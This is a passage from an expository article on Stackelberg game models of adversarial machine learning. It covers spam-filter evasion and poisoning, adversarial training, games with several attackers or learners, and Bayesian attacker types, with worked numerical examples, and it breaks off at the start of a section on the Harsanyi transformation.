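# Stackelberg Games with More Than Two Players in Adversarial Machine Learning

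## The two-player game between a learner and an attacker

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, chooses first, and the other players, the followers, observe that choice before making their own. The game is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described markets in which one firm sets its output and a rival adjusts to it. Adversarial machine learning is the study of what happens to predictive models when someone deliberately alters data to make them err. It can be modeled as a Stackelberg game because attackers can often observe a model in use before choosing how to alter the data. For example, a spammer can send trial messages through a spam filter, see which ones arrive, and rewrite the ones that were blocked.

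Most research on Stackelberg games in adversarial machine learning studies a game between a learner, who chooses a predictive model, and an attacker, who adapts to it. Real systems often have more than two players. A malware detector faces many groups of malware writers with different aims, and one spammer may try to get past the filters of many email providers at once. Games with several attackers or several learners raise new questions about whether an equilibrium exists and how hard it is to find, but they have the same components as the two-player game.

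### Evasion and poisoning

A spam filter learns from messages that people have labelled as spam or legitimate, and an attacker can interfere at two points. In evasion, the attacker alters the messages it sends to the already trained filter. In poisoning, the attacker alters the messages the filter will learn from, so that training goes wrong. Poisoning usually requires some access to the training data. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2019) write in *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning* that evasion is easier and therefore more heavily researched.

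Even a crude evasion attack can get much more spam past a filter. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) tested a naive Bayes filter, a standard type that scores messages by their words. They altered spam messages by adding a single word that is common in legitimate mail. The filter's accuracy fell from 0.886 to 0.761, and the share of spam that got through rose from 0.19 to 0.50, with wide variation between repetitions. Errors on legitimate mail stayed the same because the attack did not change those messages.

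### Costs, best responses and equilibria

Each player has a loss that depends on both players' choices. The learner's loss is its prediction error. The attacker's loss combines how far the model's output is from what the attacker wants and how much the attacker changed the data. The amount of change matters because a spam message that is altered too much no longer works as an advertisement. A player's best response is the choice that minimises its own loss, given the other player's choice.

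A very small example makes this concrete. A data point has one feature, x = 1, and a true value, y = 1. The model predicts θx, where θ is a weight that the learner chooses. The attacker wants the prediction to be z = 2, and can change x to x′ at a cost of λ(x′ − x)², with λ = 1. Its total cost is

(θx′ − z)² + λ(x′ − x)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives the attacker's best response, x′ = (λx + zθ)/(λ + θ²), which here is (1 + 2θ)/(1 + θ²). Suppose the attacker alters half the data and the learner's loss is its average squared error, ½(θ − 1)² + ½(θx′ − 1)².

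A learner who ignores the attacker sets θ = 1, which fits the clean data perfectly. The attacker then moves x to 1.5, which makes the prediction 1.5 and the learner's loss ½ × 0.25 = 0.125.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing only its own choice. For a fixed x′, the learner's best weight is (1 + x′)/(1 + x′²). Combining this with the attacker's formula gives θ⁵ − θ⁴ + 4θ³ + θ² − 2 = 0, which has one real root, at about 0.728.

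A Stackelberg equilibrium consists of the leader's best commitment, given how the follower will respond, and that response. A learner who leads substitutes the attacker's formula for x′ into its own cost function, rather than treating x′ as fixed, and minimises the result over θ. This gives a weight of about 0.738.

| Learner's approach | θ | x′ | Learner's cost | Attacker's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
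| Ignores the attacker | 1 | 1.5 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.728 | 1.605 | 0.0512 | 1.06 |
| Learner leads (Stackelberg) | 0.738 | 1.603 | 0.0511 | 1.03 |

Anticipating the attacker removes 59% of the learner's cost here, while committing first removes only about 0.25% of what is left. Committing first adds so little because, as the third column shows, the attacker's response hardly changes with θ near the equilibrium, so a leader has little influence over it. If the attacker reached all of the data, committing first would not help, because the learner would choose θ = 0.618 in either equilibrium, the attacked prediction would be exactly 1, and the cost would be zero.

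These definitions assume that the learner knows the attacker's target and costs. Rios Insua and colleagues object that this assumption is doubtful in security, where attackers try to conceal information. The attacker, however, needs to know less in the Stackelberg form, because it only has to observe the model.

So far each player has made a single definite choice, called a pure strategy. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over choices, and it can do better than any pure strategy. Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, give a two-by-two example, simplified here by adding 1 to every entry and setting the free parameter to ½. Model A loses 1 under the first attack and ½ under the second. Model B loses 0 under the first and 1 under the second. The attacker gains whatever the learner loses. If the learner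 commits to either model, the attacker can make the loss 1. If the learner instead picks A with probability 2/3, and the attacker sees the probabilities but not which model is drawn, both attacks give an expected loss of 2/3. The learner uses the same probabilities in the mixed Nash equilibrium, and the game has no pure one. A leader restricted to pure strategies can therefore do worse than in a mixed Nash equilibrium.

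The attacker always has exactly one best response in the one-feature example. In other games it may have several that are equally good for it but very different for the learner, so the definition needs a rule for ties. Suppose one filter leaves a spammer indifferent between two campaigns that would give the learner losses of 1 and 5, while another filter leads to a campaign that gives a loss of 3. Under the strong Stackelberg convention, an optimistic rule common in research on security games, the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, so the learner picks the first filter. The second filter is better under the pessimistic rule, where the follower picks whichever of its best responses is worst for the leader. The usual defence of the optimistic rule is that a leader with mixed strategies can often make the response it prefers strictly better for the follower by shifting its probabilities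 very slightly. Under the optimistic rule, a leader also never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium if it can use the same kind of strategy, because it can always commit to its Nash choice.

### Brückner and Scheffer's prediction game

*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) gives the standard formulation for machine learning. Brückner and Scheffer had earlier studied the version with simultaneous moves, and they listed three conditions that must hold before a learner can safely play a Nash strategy: the attacker plays its part of the equilibrium, the equilibrium is unique, and the attacker knows nothing about the model in advance. A spammer who probes the filter violates the last condition.

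In their game, message i has a feature vector xᵢ and a label yᵢ, which is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The filter gives the message a score w·xᵢ and blocks it if the score is positive. The learner solves

minimise over w:  Σᵢ cᵢ L(w·x′ᵢ, yᵢ) + (ρ/2)‖w‖²,

where the altered messages x′₁, …, x′ₙ are themselves the solution of the attacker's problem,

minimise over x′:  Σᵢ dᵢ A(w·x′ᵢ, yᵢ) + (σ/2n) Σᵢ ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖².

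Here L and A are the learner's and the attacker's losses, cᵢ and dᵢ are the weights they give to message i, ρ sets the penalty for complicated filters, and σ sets the penalty for altering messages. An optimisation problem that has another as a constraint is called a bilevel problem. Brückner and Scheffer used the pessimistic rule for ties.

Their "attacker" is a single player that combines all senders, abusive and legitimate. They stated that they were studying competition between the recipient and the senders and leaving out competition among the senders.

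To make the problem manageable, they assumed that the attacker may move a message anywhere in feature space, subject to a penalty, and that A is convex and smooth. The attacker then has a single best response, which moves each message along the filter's weight vector w, to x′ᵢ = xᵢ + τᵢw, where τᵢ depends on the slope of A at the new score. This reduces the inner problem to one equation per message. Standard software can handle the remaining problem, although it may stop at a local optimum.

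Brückner and Scheffer tried three losses for the attacker. The worst-case loss is A = −L, so the attacker wants whatever hurts the learner. The linear loss is the score itself, which suits a sender who only wants mail delivered. With equal weights of 1/n, this attacker lowers every score by ‖w‖²/σ, and a learner with the hinge loss gets a known variant of the support vector machine (a classifier that keeps a safety margin around its boundary) that requires a wider margin for spam than for legitimate mail. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^score), also penalises high scores but is almost flat for low ones, so senders of mail that already gets through have little reason to change it. Accordingly, when the penalty for altering messages was lowest in the experiments, the simulated sender added about 15 words to an average spam message and deleted about 18, but added and deleted fewer than two each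 in a legitimate message.

They tested the filters on four email collections of 75,000 to 170,000 messages. Each filter trained on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest part of a collection and then classified the later mail in chronological order, in 20 blocks. Over all blocks and collections, the Stackelberg filter with logistic loss was significantly better than an ordinary support vector machine 69 times and significantly worse 6 times. The counts were 57 and 5 against logistic regression, but only 16 and 14 against their own earlier Nash filter. As in the one-feature example, most of the benefit came from modelling the sender at all. The advantage over the ordinary methods shrank as the training set grew and nearly vanished on a collection that covered only about three months, in which spam had little time to change.

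The senders of this historical mail had been reacting to the filters of their day, not to the filters in the experiment. The results are therefore good evidence that the game produces filters that remain effective over time, but weaker evidence of how well those filters would work against an attacker who studies the published filter and responds to it.

### Who leads

Some researchers make the attacker the leader. Zhou and colleagues describe two such models, one by Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton and one by Liu and Chawla, in which the classifier adjusts after observing the attack. Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton used the equilibrium to choose features that are hard to fake. This order also suits poisoning, where the attacker alters the data before the learner trains the model. *Understanding Model Selection For Learning In Strategic Environments* (2024) gives data poisoning as a standard case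 of a learner who follows.

When the learner follows, it only has to solve an ordinary training problem on data it already has, and the attacker has the difficult problem of anticipating the learner's response. Brückner and Scheffer rejected this order for spam because an attacker that discloses its plans before the learner commits hardly resembles an adversary. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) shows that a decision-maker can bring about either order by changing how often it updates its model. A spam filter provider leads if it retrains once a year and follows if it retrains faster than spammers redesign their campaigns.

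In a zero-sum game, where one player's loss is the other's gain, following is never worse for the learner than leading. In the example with models A and B, a learner restricted to pure strategies loses 1 if it leads and ½ if it follows. Outside zero-sum games, both players may prefer the same order, and the 2021 work finds common learning problems in which both prefer the attacker's side to lead.

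The one-feature example is another such case. If the attacker moves first, knowing that the learner will then choose θ = (1 + x′)/(1 + x′²), its best choice is x′ = 1.26. The learner then chooses θ = 0.873, and its loss is 0.013, about a quarter of its loss when it moves first. The attacker's loss also falls, from 1.03 to 0.88. Both losses are lower because an attacker that moves first expects the learner to reduce the weight in response, so it changes the data less than it would if the weight were already fixed.

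### Adversarial training as the zero-sum case

Adversarial training, one of the most effective known defences for neural networks, is a Stackelberg game in which the learner leads and the players' interests are exactly opposed. It trains a model on inputs altered to make it fail. For each training example an inner search looks for the alteration δ, no larger than a fixed radius ε, that raises the model's loss the most. An outer step then changes the model's parameters θ to reduce the loss on the altered example:

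minimise over θ:  average over (x, y) of  max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of  L(f(x + δ; θ), y).

The learner's problem includes the attacker's best response, as in Brückner and Scheffer's game, but here the attacker's only aim is to make the learner fail. The attacker can make any alteration within the radius without penalty, but none beyond it. If the attacker has several best responses, it doesn't matter which it chooses, because all are equally bad for the learner.

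Gao and colleagues proved that this game has a Stackelberg equilibrium for networks of a fixed width and depth if the parameters are bounded and the loss is continuous. They also proved that the learner's equilibrium choice is the solution of adversarial training. If the loss is the margin between the highest-scoring wrong answer and the right one, the equilibrium network also has the highest accuracy under attack of any network with that structure. The proof applies to the exact optimum, but practitioners approximate the attacker's inner search with a series of small gradient steps, and training a large network is not guaranteed to find the best parameters.

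Gao and colleagues also compared the orders of play for a finite training set. The learner's loss is highest when the learner leads, lower or equal in a simultaneous game with mixed strategies, and lowest when the attacker leads. In the two-model example, the losses are 1, 2/3 and 1/2 respectively, so all three can differ.

The zero-sum assumption is cautious, and it makes the learner less accurate when the attacker wants something other than harm. In Brückner and Scheffer's spam experiments, the filter trained against the worst-case sender did worse than the one trained against the logistic sender 48 times and better 9 times. Spammers want to get their mail delivered, which is a different goal from doing the filter as much harm as possible.

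### Why the general problem is hard, and a version that is not

Bilevel problems are NP-hard even when every objective and constraint is linear, so no known method solves every instance in time polynomial in its size. For example, suppose the leader chooses a number u between 0 and 1, and the follower chooses the largest v that satisfies v ≤ u and v ≤ 1 − u. The follower's answer is the smaller of u and 1 − u. If the leader's objective penalizes v, the leader can avoid the penalty only by setting u to 0 or 1. The follower's response thus turns a continuous choice into a yes-or-no choice, and a leader with many such numbers, linked by linear constraints, faces the kind of problem that makes integer programming hard. In prediction games, the difficulty likewise comes from limits on how the attacker may change the data, which create kinks in the attacker's response as the model changes.

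Bishop, Tran-Thanh and Gerding (2020), in *Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data*, found a version that escapes this difficulty. Both players have squared losses, the model is linear, and the attacker can change the features without limit at a cost of γ per unit of squared distance. This is the one-feature example on a larger scale, with every data point attacked. The attacker's best response again has a formula, and after it the model's predictions are

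(Xw + αz)/(1 + α), with α = ‖w‖²/γ,

where the rows of X are the original data points and z lists the attacker's targets. Each prediction is a weighted average of the honest prediction and the attacker's target, and larger weights in the model give the attacker more pull. The learner's whole problem is to bring this average close to the true values y. It is still not convex, but its structure is simple: a ratio of quadratic functions with one quadratic condition linking α to w. For problems of this form there is an exact convex equivalent.

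Bishop and colleagues used that fact indirectly. They guessed the lowest achievable loss, tested the guess by solving a semidefinite program (a convex problem with a condition on a matrix), and repeated this over a narrowing range, solving about 30 such programs in all. *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) showed that one semidefinite program is enough, and then reduced it to a second-order cone program, a kind of convex problem that is much faster to solve. The paper also compared methods on data about 1,599 red wines, where a producer alters chemical measurements to get a better quality score. The global methods predicted more accurately than ridge regression, which ignores the producer, and than Brückner and Scheffer's local approach.

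Solving the cone program still requires a full spectral decomposition of a matrix, which is slow when there are many features. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, removed that step with a change of variables that turns the game into ordinary least squares with the unknowns restricted to a sphere of radius 1. In the one-feature example with all data attacked, the weight θ = 0.618 gives α = 0.382. The new variables are then 2θ/(1 + α) = 0.894 and (α − 1)/(α + 1) = −0.447, and their squares add up to 1. With this method, the running time for a given accuracy is nearly proportional to the number of nonzero entries in the data.

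*Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, April 2026) presents another solver for the spherical problem. The solver keeps two copies of the unknowns, one that fits the data and one that stays on the sphere, and pulls them together step by step. The matrix in the fitting step never changes, so the algorithm factorises it once and reuses the result. It converges to the global optimum only if one penalty parameter is large enough. On real datasets, its objective values matched those of the cone program to within about one part in 10,000.

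| Method | Features × data points | Time | Earlier methods, same experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone program (2021) | 2,000 × 1,000 | 0.8 s | 7,496 s (repeated semidefinite programs) |
| Spherical least squares (2022) | 30,000 × 15,000, 0.1% nonzero | 0.24 s | 1,082 s (cone program) |
| Two-copy solver (2026) | 30,000 × 15,000, 0.01% nonzero | 0.68 s | 342 s (cone program), 1.35 s (2022 solver) |

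The 2021 time in the table includes the spectral decomposition. Wang and colleagues excluded it when they reported a speed-up of more than 20,000 times, and including it brings the factor closer to 10,000. The 2026 advance is narrower than the comparison with the cone program suggests. With 90,000 data points instead of 15,000, the 2022 solver took 2.8 seconds and the 2026 solver took 9.0. On dense data, the 2022 solver was often about as fast as the 2026 solver or faster.

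A laptop can now solve games with thousands of features in seconds if the model is linear, both players use squared loss, and the learner knows the attacker's targets and the penalty for each change the attacker makes. Wei and colleagues leave other losses and nonlinear models to future work.

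## How games with more players are arranged, and when they reduce to two

Suppose there are n learners and m attackers. Learner i chooses a model θᵢ and has loss Lᵢ, and attacker j chooses an alteration aⱼ and has cost Cⱼ. Each loss or cost may depend on every player's choice. Let θ = (θ₁, …, θₙ) and a = (a₁, …, aₘ), and let a₋ⱼ be the choices of all attackers except j. The learners lead and the attackers follow unless stated otherwise.

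### One learner and many attackers

An antivirus company ships the same detector to all its customers, so every malware author can test programs against it. Zhou and colleagues describe some malware authors who disguise a program's data by encoding it and others who scramble the order in which its code runs. Each malware author observes the detector but not what the others are preparing. *Stability of ideal Nash equilibrium points in generalized multi-criteria games* (2026) likewise defines the general case as one in which the followers know the leader's decision and then choose simultaneously, without communicating.

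Once the learner has committed to θ, the attackers play a game among themselves, the followers' subgame. Their choices are in equilibrium if, for every attacker j and every alternative a′ⱼ,

Cⱼ(θ, aⱼ, a₋ⱼ) ≤ Cⱼ(θ, a′ⱼ, a₋ⱼ).

Let E(θ) be the set of these equilibria. The learner then solves one of two problems:

optimistic: minimise over θ the smallest L(θ, a) with a in E(θ)

pessimistic: minimise over θ the largest L(θ, a) with a in E(θ).

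With one attacker, the two rules give different results only when the attacker is indifferent between responses. Several attackers can have more than one equilibrium in their subgame even if none of them is indifferent, so the choice of rule matters more often.

### Many learners and one attacker

A spammer who writes one template to get past the filters of many email providers faces many leaders. *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners* (Tong, Yu and colleagues, 2018) models this case. The learners train their models at the same time, without seeing one another's. The attacker then observes all the models and chooses a single alteration against every learner.

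Let b(θ) be the attacker's best response. The models are in equilibrium if, for every learner i and every alternative θ′ᵢ,

Lᵢ(θ, b(θ)) ≤ Lᵢ(θ′, b(θ′)),

where θ′ is θ with learner i's model replaced by θ′ᵢ. Each learner takes the other models as fixed but allows for the attacker's reaction to its own. Because b(θ) is a known function, the learners can substitute it into their losses, and the attacker drops out. Tong and colleagues use this step to turn a Stackelberg game with n + 1 players into a simultaneous game among n learners.

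The learners' game separates further, into two-player problems, if the attacker can tailor its attack to each learner at a separate cost. Suppose C = Σᵢ cᵢ(θᵢ, aᵢ), and learner i's loss depends only on θᵢ and aᵢ. Then the best attack on learner i, bᵢ(θᵢ), depends only on θᵢ, and learner i minimises Lᵢ(θᵢ, bᵢ(θᵢ)). For agencies that guard different targets, *Multidefender Security Games* (2015) likewise accepts a single-defender model if the agencies' decisions are entirely independent. It notes that an attacker with limited resources links those decisions, because an attack on one target leaves fewer resources for attacking the others.

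A shared template also links the learners. In the one-feature example, an attacker who faces several learners chooses x′ = (λx + zΣθᵢ)/(λ + Σθᵢ²). This is 1.5 against one learner with θ = 1 and 5/3 against two such learners. The attacker alters the data more in the second case because the same alteration works against both learners, and each learner's loss rises from 0.125 to 0.222. The effect can reverse if the models differ. In experiments with decision trees, *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) found that an attack aimed at more trees at once was weaker on any individual tree.

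### Many of both

If several email providers publish filters and many spam groups respond, both levels contain a game. Kulkarni and Shanbhag (2012), in *A Shared-Constraint Approach to Multi-leader Multi-follower Games*, give the general form, which they apply mainly to electricity markets. Leaders move simultaneously, then followers observe all the leaders' choices and move simultaneously. Since the followers may have several equilibria, each leader also has to guess which one will occur. In equilibrium, learner i's model θᵢ and guess aⁱ together

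minimise Lᵢ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ, aⁱ) subject to aⁱ being in E(θ).

This is the optimistic version, in which each leader guesses that the followers will respond in the way that suits it best. These guesses may conflict. For example, if the spam groups could settle on either of two providers as their main target, each provider may plan on the other being chosen. Equilibria can also fail to exist, even in quite simple games of this kind. According to *An Existence Result for Hierarchical Stackelberg v/s Stackelberg Games* (2014), earlier existence proofs covered only cases where the followers have exactly one equilibrium for each set of leaders' choices.

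### Several attackers, or one attacker of unknown type

A learner may not know what type of attacker it will face. Dasgupta and Collins (2019), in *A Survey of Game Theoretic Approaches for Adversarial Machine Learning*, describe the usual model, a Bayesian game in which the learner knows the probability of each type but not which one it faces. This differs from facing several attackers at once, but the literature often treats the two as the same. For example, Zhou and colleagues start with one antivirus product that faces many malware authors, then define a game in which the leader may face one of many types.

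If bₜ(θ) is the best response of type t, which has probability pₜ, the two problems are

one attacker of unknown type: minimise Σₜ pₜ Lₜ(θ, bₜ(θ))

m attackers present: minimise L(θ, b₁(θ), …, bₘ(θ)).

A game with several attackers is equivalent to a game with one attacker of several possible types if the attackers do not affect one another and the learner's total loss is a sum with one term per attacker. De Nittis, Marchesi and Gatti (2018), in *Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games (Extended Version)*, state this as a theorem that converts either game into the other by matching each attacker with one type. They illustrate such games with a guard who patrols an airport, a bank and a church against two gangs. Each gang picks one building. The guard gains only by catching a gang, and a gang gains only by escaping.

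| | Airport | Bank | Church |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard's gain from catching gang 1 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Guard's gain from catching gang 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Gang 1's gain if it escapes | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Gang 2's gain if it escapes | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Guard's best patrol (probabilities) | 7/13 | 1/13 | 5/13 |

With this patrol, gang 1 expects 48/13 from every building and, under the optimistic rule, chooses the airport. Gang 2 prefers the bank. The guard expects 9 × 7/13 + 1 × 1/13 = 64/13, or about 4.92. If only one gang comes, each with probability ½, all the guard's expected gains halve, so the best patrol stays the same. Under the pessimistic rule, the guard can get arbitrarily close to 64/13 by guarding the airport slightly less, but cannot reach it. De Nittis and colleagues point out that this is why pessimistic games often lack an exact best commitment.

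The equivalence fails when the total harm is not the sum of the harm from each attacker. Suppose a network is lost as soon as one intruder gets in. Detector A always stops type 1 and never stops type 2. Detector B stops each intruder with probability 0.45, independently, whatever its type. Against one intruder, equally likely to be of either type, A fails 50% of the time and B fails 55% of the time, so A is better. If one intruder of each type is present, A always fails, while B fails about 80% of the time (1 − 0.45² ≈ 0.80), so B is better.

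A learner can also face both situations at once, with several followers who each have a hidden type. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Personnat, Lin and colleagues, 2025) models n followers, each with one of K types, which may be correlated. Ten followers with three possible types each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) also fixes the number of attackers in each round and lets their types vary.

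### Attackers who do not affect one another

Extra attackers do not always make the game harder. Suppose attacker j's cost depends only on the model and its own alteration, so that Cⱼ = cⱼ(θ, aⱼ). The equilibrium condition for attacker j then no longer mentions the others, and each attacker simply plays a best response to the model. Moreover,

min over a of Σⱼ cⱼ(θ, aⱼ) = Σⱼ min over aⱼ of cⱼ(θ, aⱼ).

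A single attacker who controls all the alterations and minimizes the total cost would therefore make the same choices. Brückner and Scheffer's spam game satisfies this condition because the combined sender's cost is a sum with a separate term for each message, so it makes no difference whether one spammer or many own the messages.

The reduction produces one game between the learner and a combined attacker, rather than m separate games, because the learner must use the same model against every attack. If two attackers' responses give the learner losses of (θ − 1)² and (θ − 3)², the separate games have solutions 1 and 3, while the best single model is θ = 2. Zhou and colleagues reduce a game with independent followers of m types to m single-follower games, but the learner must still combine the m resulting models, which it does by choosing among them at random. The combined attacker may also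 behave unlike any individual attacker. Cheng, Chen and Hong (2021), in *Single-Leader-Multiple-Followers Stackelberg Security Game with Hypergame Framework*, note that one attacker's equilibrium strategy in a standard security game is to attack a single target, whereas several attackers with different preferences may attack several.

The reduction fails when one attacker's choice changes another's costs. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of collusion between attackers with different goals, gives an example. An attacker looking for an input that fools a model sends it many queries and usually discards the unsuccessful ones. Another attacker, who wants to copy the model, could use those queries and the model's answers. The two can trade the data or share the cost of collecting it. Suppose the queries cost 1,000 and a copy of the model is worth 700. The second attacker would not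 attack alone, but would if the first paid half.

Not every pair of attacks helps in this way. SSG's *Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2026) summarises the team's experiments, in which poisoning the training data did little to help another attacker copy the model. Copying the model did combine well with attempts to infer properties of the training data, such as the proportion of women in it. A learner therefore has to check whether the particular attacks it expects are independent.

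### Attackers who act as one

If all attackers have the same cost function C and choose their alterations jointly, they solve

min over (a₁, …, aₘ) of C(θ, a₁, …, aₘ),

which is the problem of one attacker with a longer list of choices. Both conditions matter. Suppose two attackers each choose target A or B, and both pay 0 if they meet at A, 1 if they meet at B and 2 if they split up. Meeting at B is a Nash equilibrium, because either attacker would pay more by switching alone. A single attacker would always choose A for both. Attackers with identical goals who cannot coordinate may thus do less well than one attacker would.

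Attackers with different goals may also coordinate, for example by minimising the sum of their costs and sharing the gains. The group acts as one player only as long as every member does at least as well inside it as outside. Gholami, Wilder and colleagues (2016), in *Toward Addressing Collusion among Human Adversaries in Security Games*, cite groups of poachers who share storage and transport. A defender can try to make leaving the group attractive to one member. In the paper's experiments with human players, decisions about whether to collude were far from rational, and defences based on a model of imperfect rationality did better than those based on perfect rationality.

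### Guarding only against the worst attack

A learner may decide to prepare for whichever attack does the most damage. Let Sⱼ be the set of alterations that attacker j can make to an input x. Then

maxⱼ max over δ in Sⱼ of L(θ, x + δ) = max over δ in S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₘ of L(θ, x + δ).

The right-hand side is the inner problem of adversarial training, with a single opponent who can choose from a larger set of alterations. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, use it to define a model's error against several kinds of attack, and contrast that error with the average over the attacks.

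The average error across attacks can be much lower than the error when an opponent picks the worst attack for each image. Suppose a classifier is tested on two images, and noise fools it only on the first while rotation fools it only on the second. Each attack alone gives an error rate of ½, and so does their average, but an opponent who picks the worse attack for each image gives an error rate of 1. The average keeps a separate alteration of each image for every attack, so it does not reduce to one opponent with one alteration per image.

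The reduction fails when an attacker combines attacks, because a slightly rotated image with a little noise may lie outside every Sⱼ. Tramèr and Boneh proved that mixing two kinds of size-limited noise doesn't help the attacker against a linear classifier, but that mixing noise with rotation helps in a simple statistical model. The learner can restore the reduction by adding the mixtures to the opponent's set, if it anticipates them. If the attackers have goals other than maximizing the learner's loss, the worst case is only an upper limit on that loss.

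### A game solved in both orders

*Adversarial Clustering* (Wei, Xi and Kantarcioglu, 2018) solves two versions of a game between one learner and up to three attackers, one with the learner as leader and the other with the learner as follower. The setting is network security, where most data has no labels. The algorithm draws a "defensive wall" around the centre of the normal data, treats objects inside the wall as fairly safe, and sends the rest for closer inspection.

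The learner chooses the wall's size α, the fraction of normal objects inside it if they follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Each attacker controls a separate cluster of objects and chooses an attack strength t between 0 and 1, which moves each object X towards the normal centre μ:

Xᵗ = μ + (1 − t)(X − μ).

At t = 1 every object is at the centre. The learner is penalised for normal objects outside the wall and much more heavily for attack objects inside it (20 times as heavily when there is one attacker). Attackers gain from objects that get inside, minus a penalty for moving them that grows logarithmically, linearly or exponentially with distance. The equilibria below come from a search over a fine grid of wall sizes and attack strengths.

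| Attackers | Penalty | Wall size, learner leads | Attack strength | Wall size, learner follows | Attack strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logarithmic | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 1 | Linear | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| 1 | Exponential | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| 3 | Logarithmic | 0.71 | 0.58–0.65 | 0.89 | 0.39–0.56 |
| 3 | Linear | 0.38 | 0.72–0.78 | 0.88 | 0.44–0.58 |
| 3 | Exponential | 0.20 | 0.78–0.89 | 0.89 | 0.41–0.58 |

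A learner who leads always draws a smaller wall and meets stronger attacks. This is probably because attackers who move first hold back, as in the one-feature example, since they expect the learner to shrink the wall if their objects come too close. The leading learner's wall also varies far more with the attackers' penalties, from 0.20 to 0.83, so a learner who leads has more to lose from misjudging them. The researchers also tried diamond-shaped walls, which were again smaller in all six settings when the learner led. With three attackers, the diamond-shaped walls led one attacker to hardly attack.

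For practical use, Wei, Xi and Kantarcioglu took the follower's role and recommended α between 0.6 and 0.8, which is more cautious than any of the follower equilibria. On a standard set of network intrusion records, about 40% of them attacks, the median share of normal objects inside the walls was 85% to 87%. This test gives little guidance on the best wall size, because the share barely changed as α rose from 0.6 to 0.95 and the recorded attackers could not react to the wall.

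The three-attacker game in fact reduces to two players in both orders. When the learner leads, each attacker's gain depends only on the wall and its own attack, so the attackers separate. When the attackers lead, the paper describes them as non-cooperative, but its equations choose all the attack strengths together to maximise the sum of the attackers' gains, as one player would. If Aⱼ is attacker j's gain and h(t) is the wall the learner draws in response, the joint optimum requires, for each attacker i,

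∂Aᵢ/∂tᵢ + Σⱼ (∂Aⱼ/∂h)(∂h/∂tᵢ) = 0.

An attacker who cared only about its own gain would keep just the j = i term of the sum. The other terms are negative if stronger attacks shrink the wall and a smaller wall hurts everyone. In that case, such attackers would ignore the harm they do to one another and attack harder, and the learner would probably draw a smaller wall than the 0.88 or 0.89 in the table.

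## One learner facing an attacker of unknown type

In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, the learner knows only the probability pₜ of each of the attacker's m possible types. These probabilities form the prior. Each type has its own payoff table, which lists both players' payoffs when the learner uses model i and the attacker uses attack j.

The learner commits to a mixture of models, using model i with probability xᵢ. The attacker knows its own type and the mixture, but not which model the learner will draw, and it chooses the attack with the highest expected payoff for its type. It need not randomise, because a random choice between attacks cannot beat the best of them. For each mixture, the learner works out how every type would respond and averages its own payoffs, weighted by the prior over types. It then picks the mixture with the highest average.

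### A game with two types

Suppose the learner has two classifiers, A and B, and the attacker has two attacks, 1 and 2. The attacker is either strong or mild, and both types want to minimize the learner's accuracy. The table gives that accuracy for each classifier alone and for a learner who uses A with probability q.

| | Strong, attack 1 | Strong, attack 2 | Mild, attack 1 | Mild, attack 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
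| A alone | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| B alone | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| A with probability q | 0.8 − 0.6q | 0.4 + 0.4q | 0.8 − 0.1q | 0.6 + 0.3q |

The strong type prefers attack 2 when q is below 0.4 and attack 1 when q is above 0.4. The mild type makes the same switch at q = 0.5. When q is below 0.4, both types use attack 2, so raising q improves accuracy against both. When q is above 0.5, both use attack 1, so raising q reduces accuracy against both. The best q therefore lies between 0.4 and 0.5.

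As q rises from 0.4 to 0.5, accuracy falls steadily by a total of 0.06 against the strong type and rises steadily by a total of 0.03 against the mild type. Raising q therefore increases expected accuracy only if the mild type is more than twice as likely as the strong one. The best q is 0.4 if the mild type's probability is below 2/3 and 0.5 if it is above 2/3. At exactly 2/3, every q from 0.4 to 0.5 is equally good.

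If the types are equally likely, the best mixture has an expected accuracy of 0.64, compared with 0.45 for A alone and 0.50 for B alone. A learner who knew the type in advance would get 0.56 against the strong type and 0.75 against the mild one, or 0.655 on average. Randomising adds 0.14 to the accuracy of the better single classifier, while knowing the type would add only another 0.015, so a wrong prior does little harm. The worst mistake, choosing q = 0.5 when the attacker is certain to be strong, lowers accuracy by 0.06.

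These figures assume the attacker always finds its best attack. Zhou and colleagues warn that a learner who sticks to the equilibrium against a poor opponent gives up a chance to exploit its mistakes. If the strong type used attack 2 out of habit, A alone would be right 80% of the time and the mixture with q = 0.4 only 56%. But if the attacker noticed and switched to attack 1, A's accuracy would fall to 20%. Zhou and colleagues advise leaving the equilibrium only when the odds are clearly in the learner's favour.

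### Solving the game without listing every combined response

One way to solve such a game starts with the Harsanyi transformation, which replaces the types with a single attacker who decides in advance what each type would do. If each of m types has J attacks, the single attacker has Jᵐ combined responses. For each combined response, the learner can find the mixtures to which it is the best response, then pick the best mixture overall. With two types and two attacks, there are 2² = 4 cases. The accuracies below are for equally likely types.

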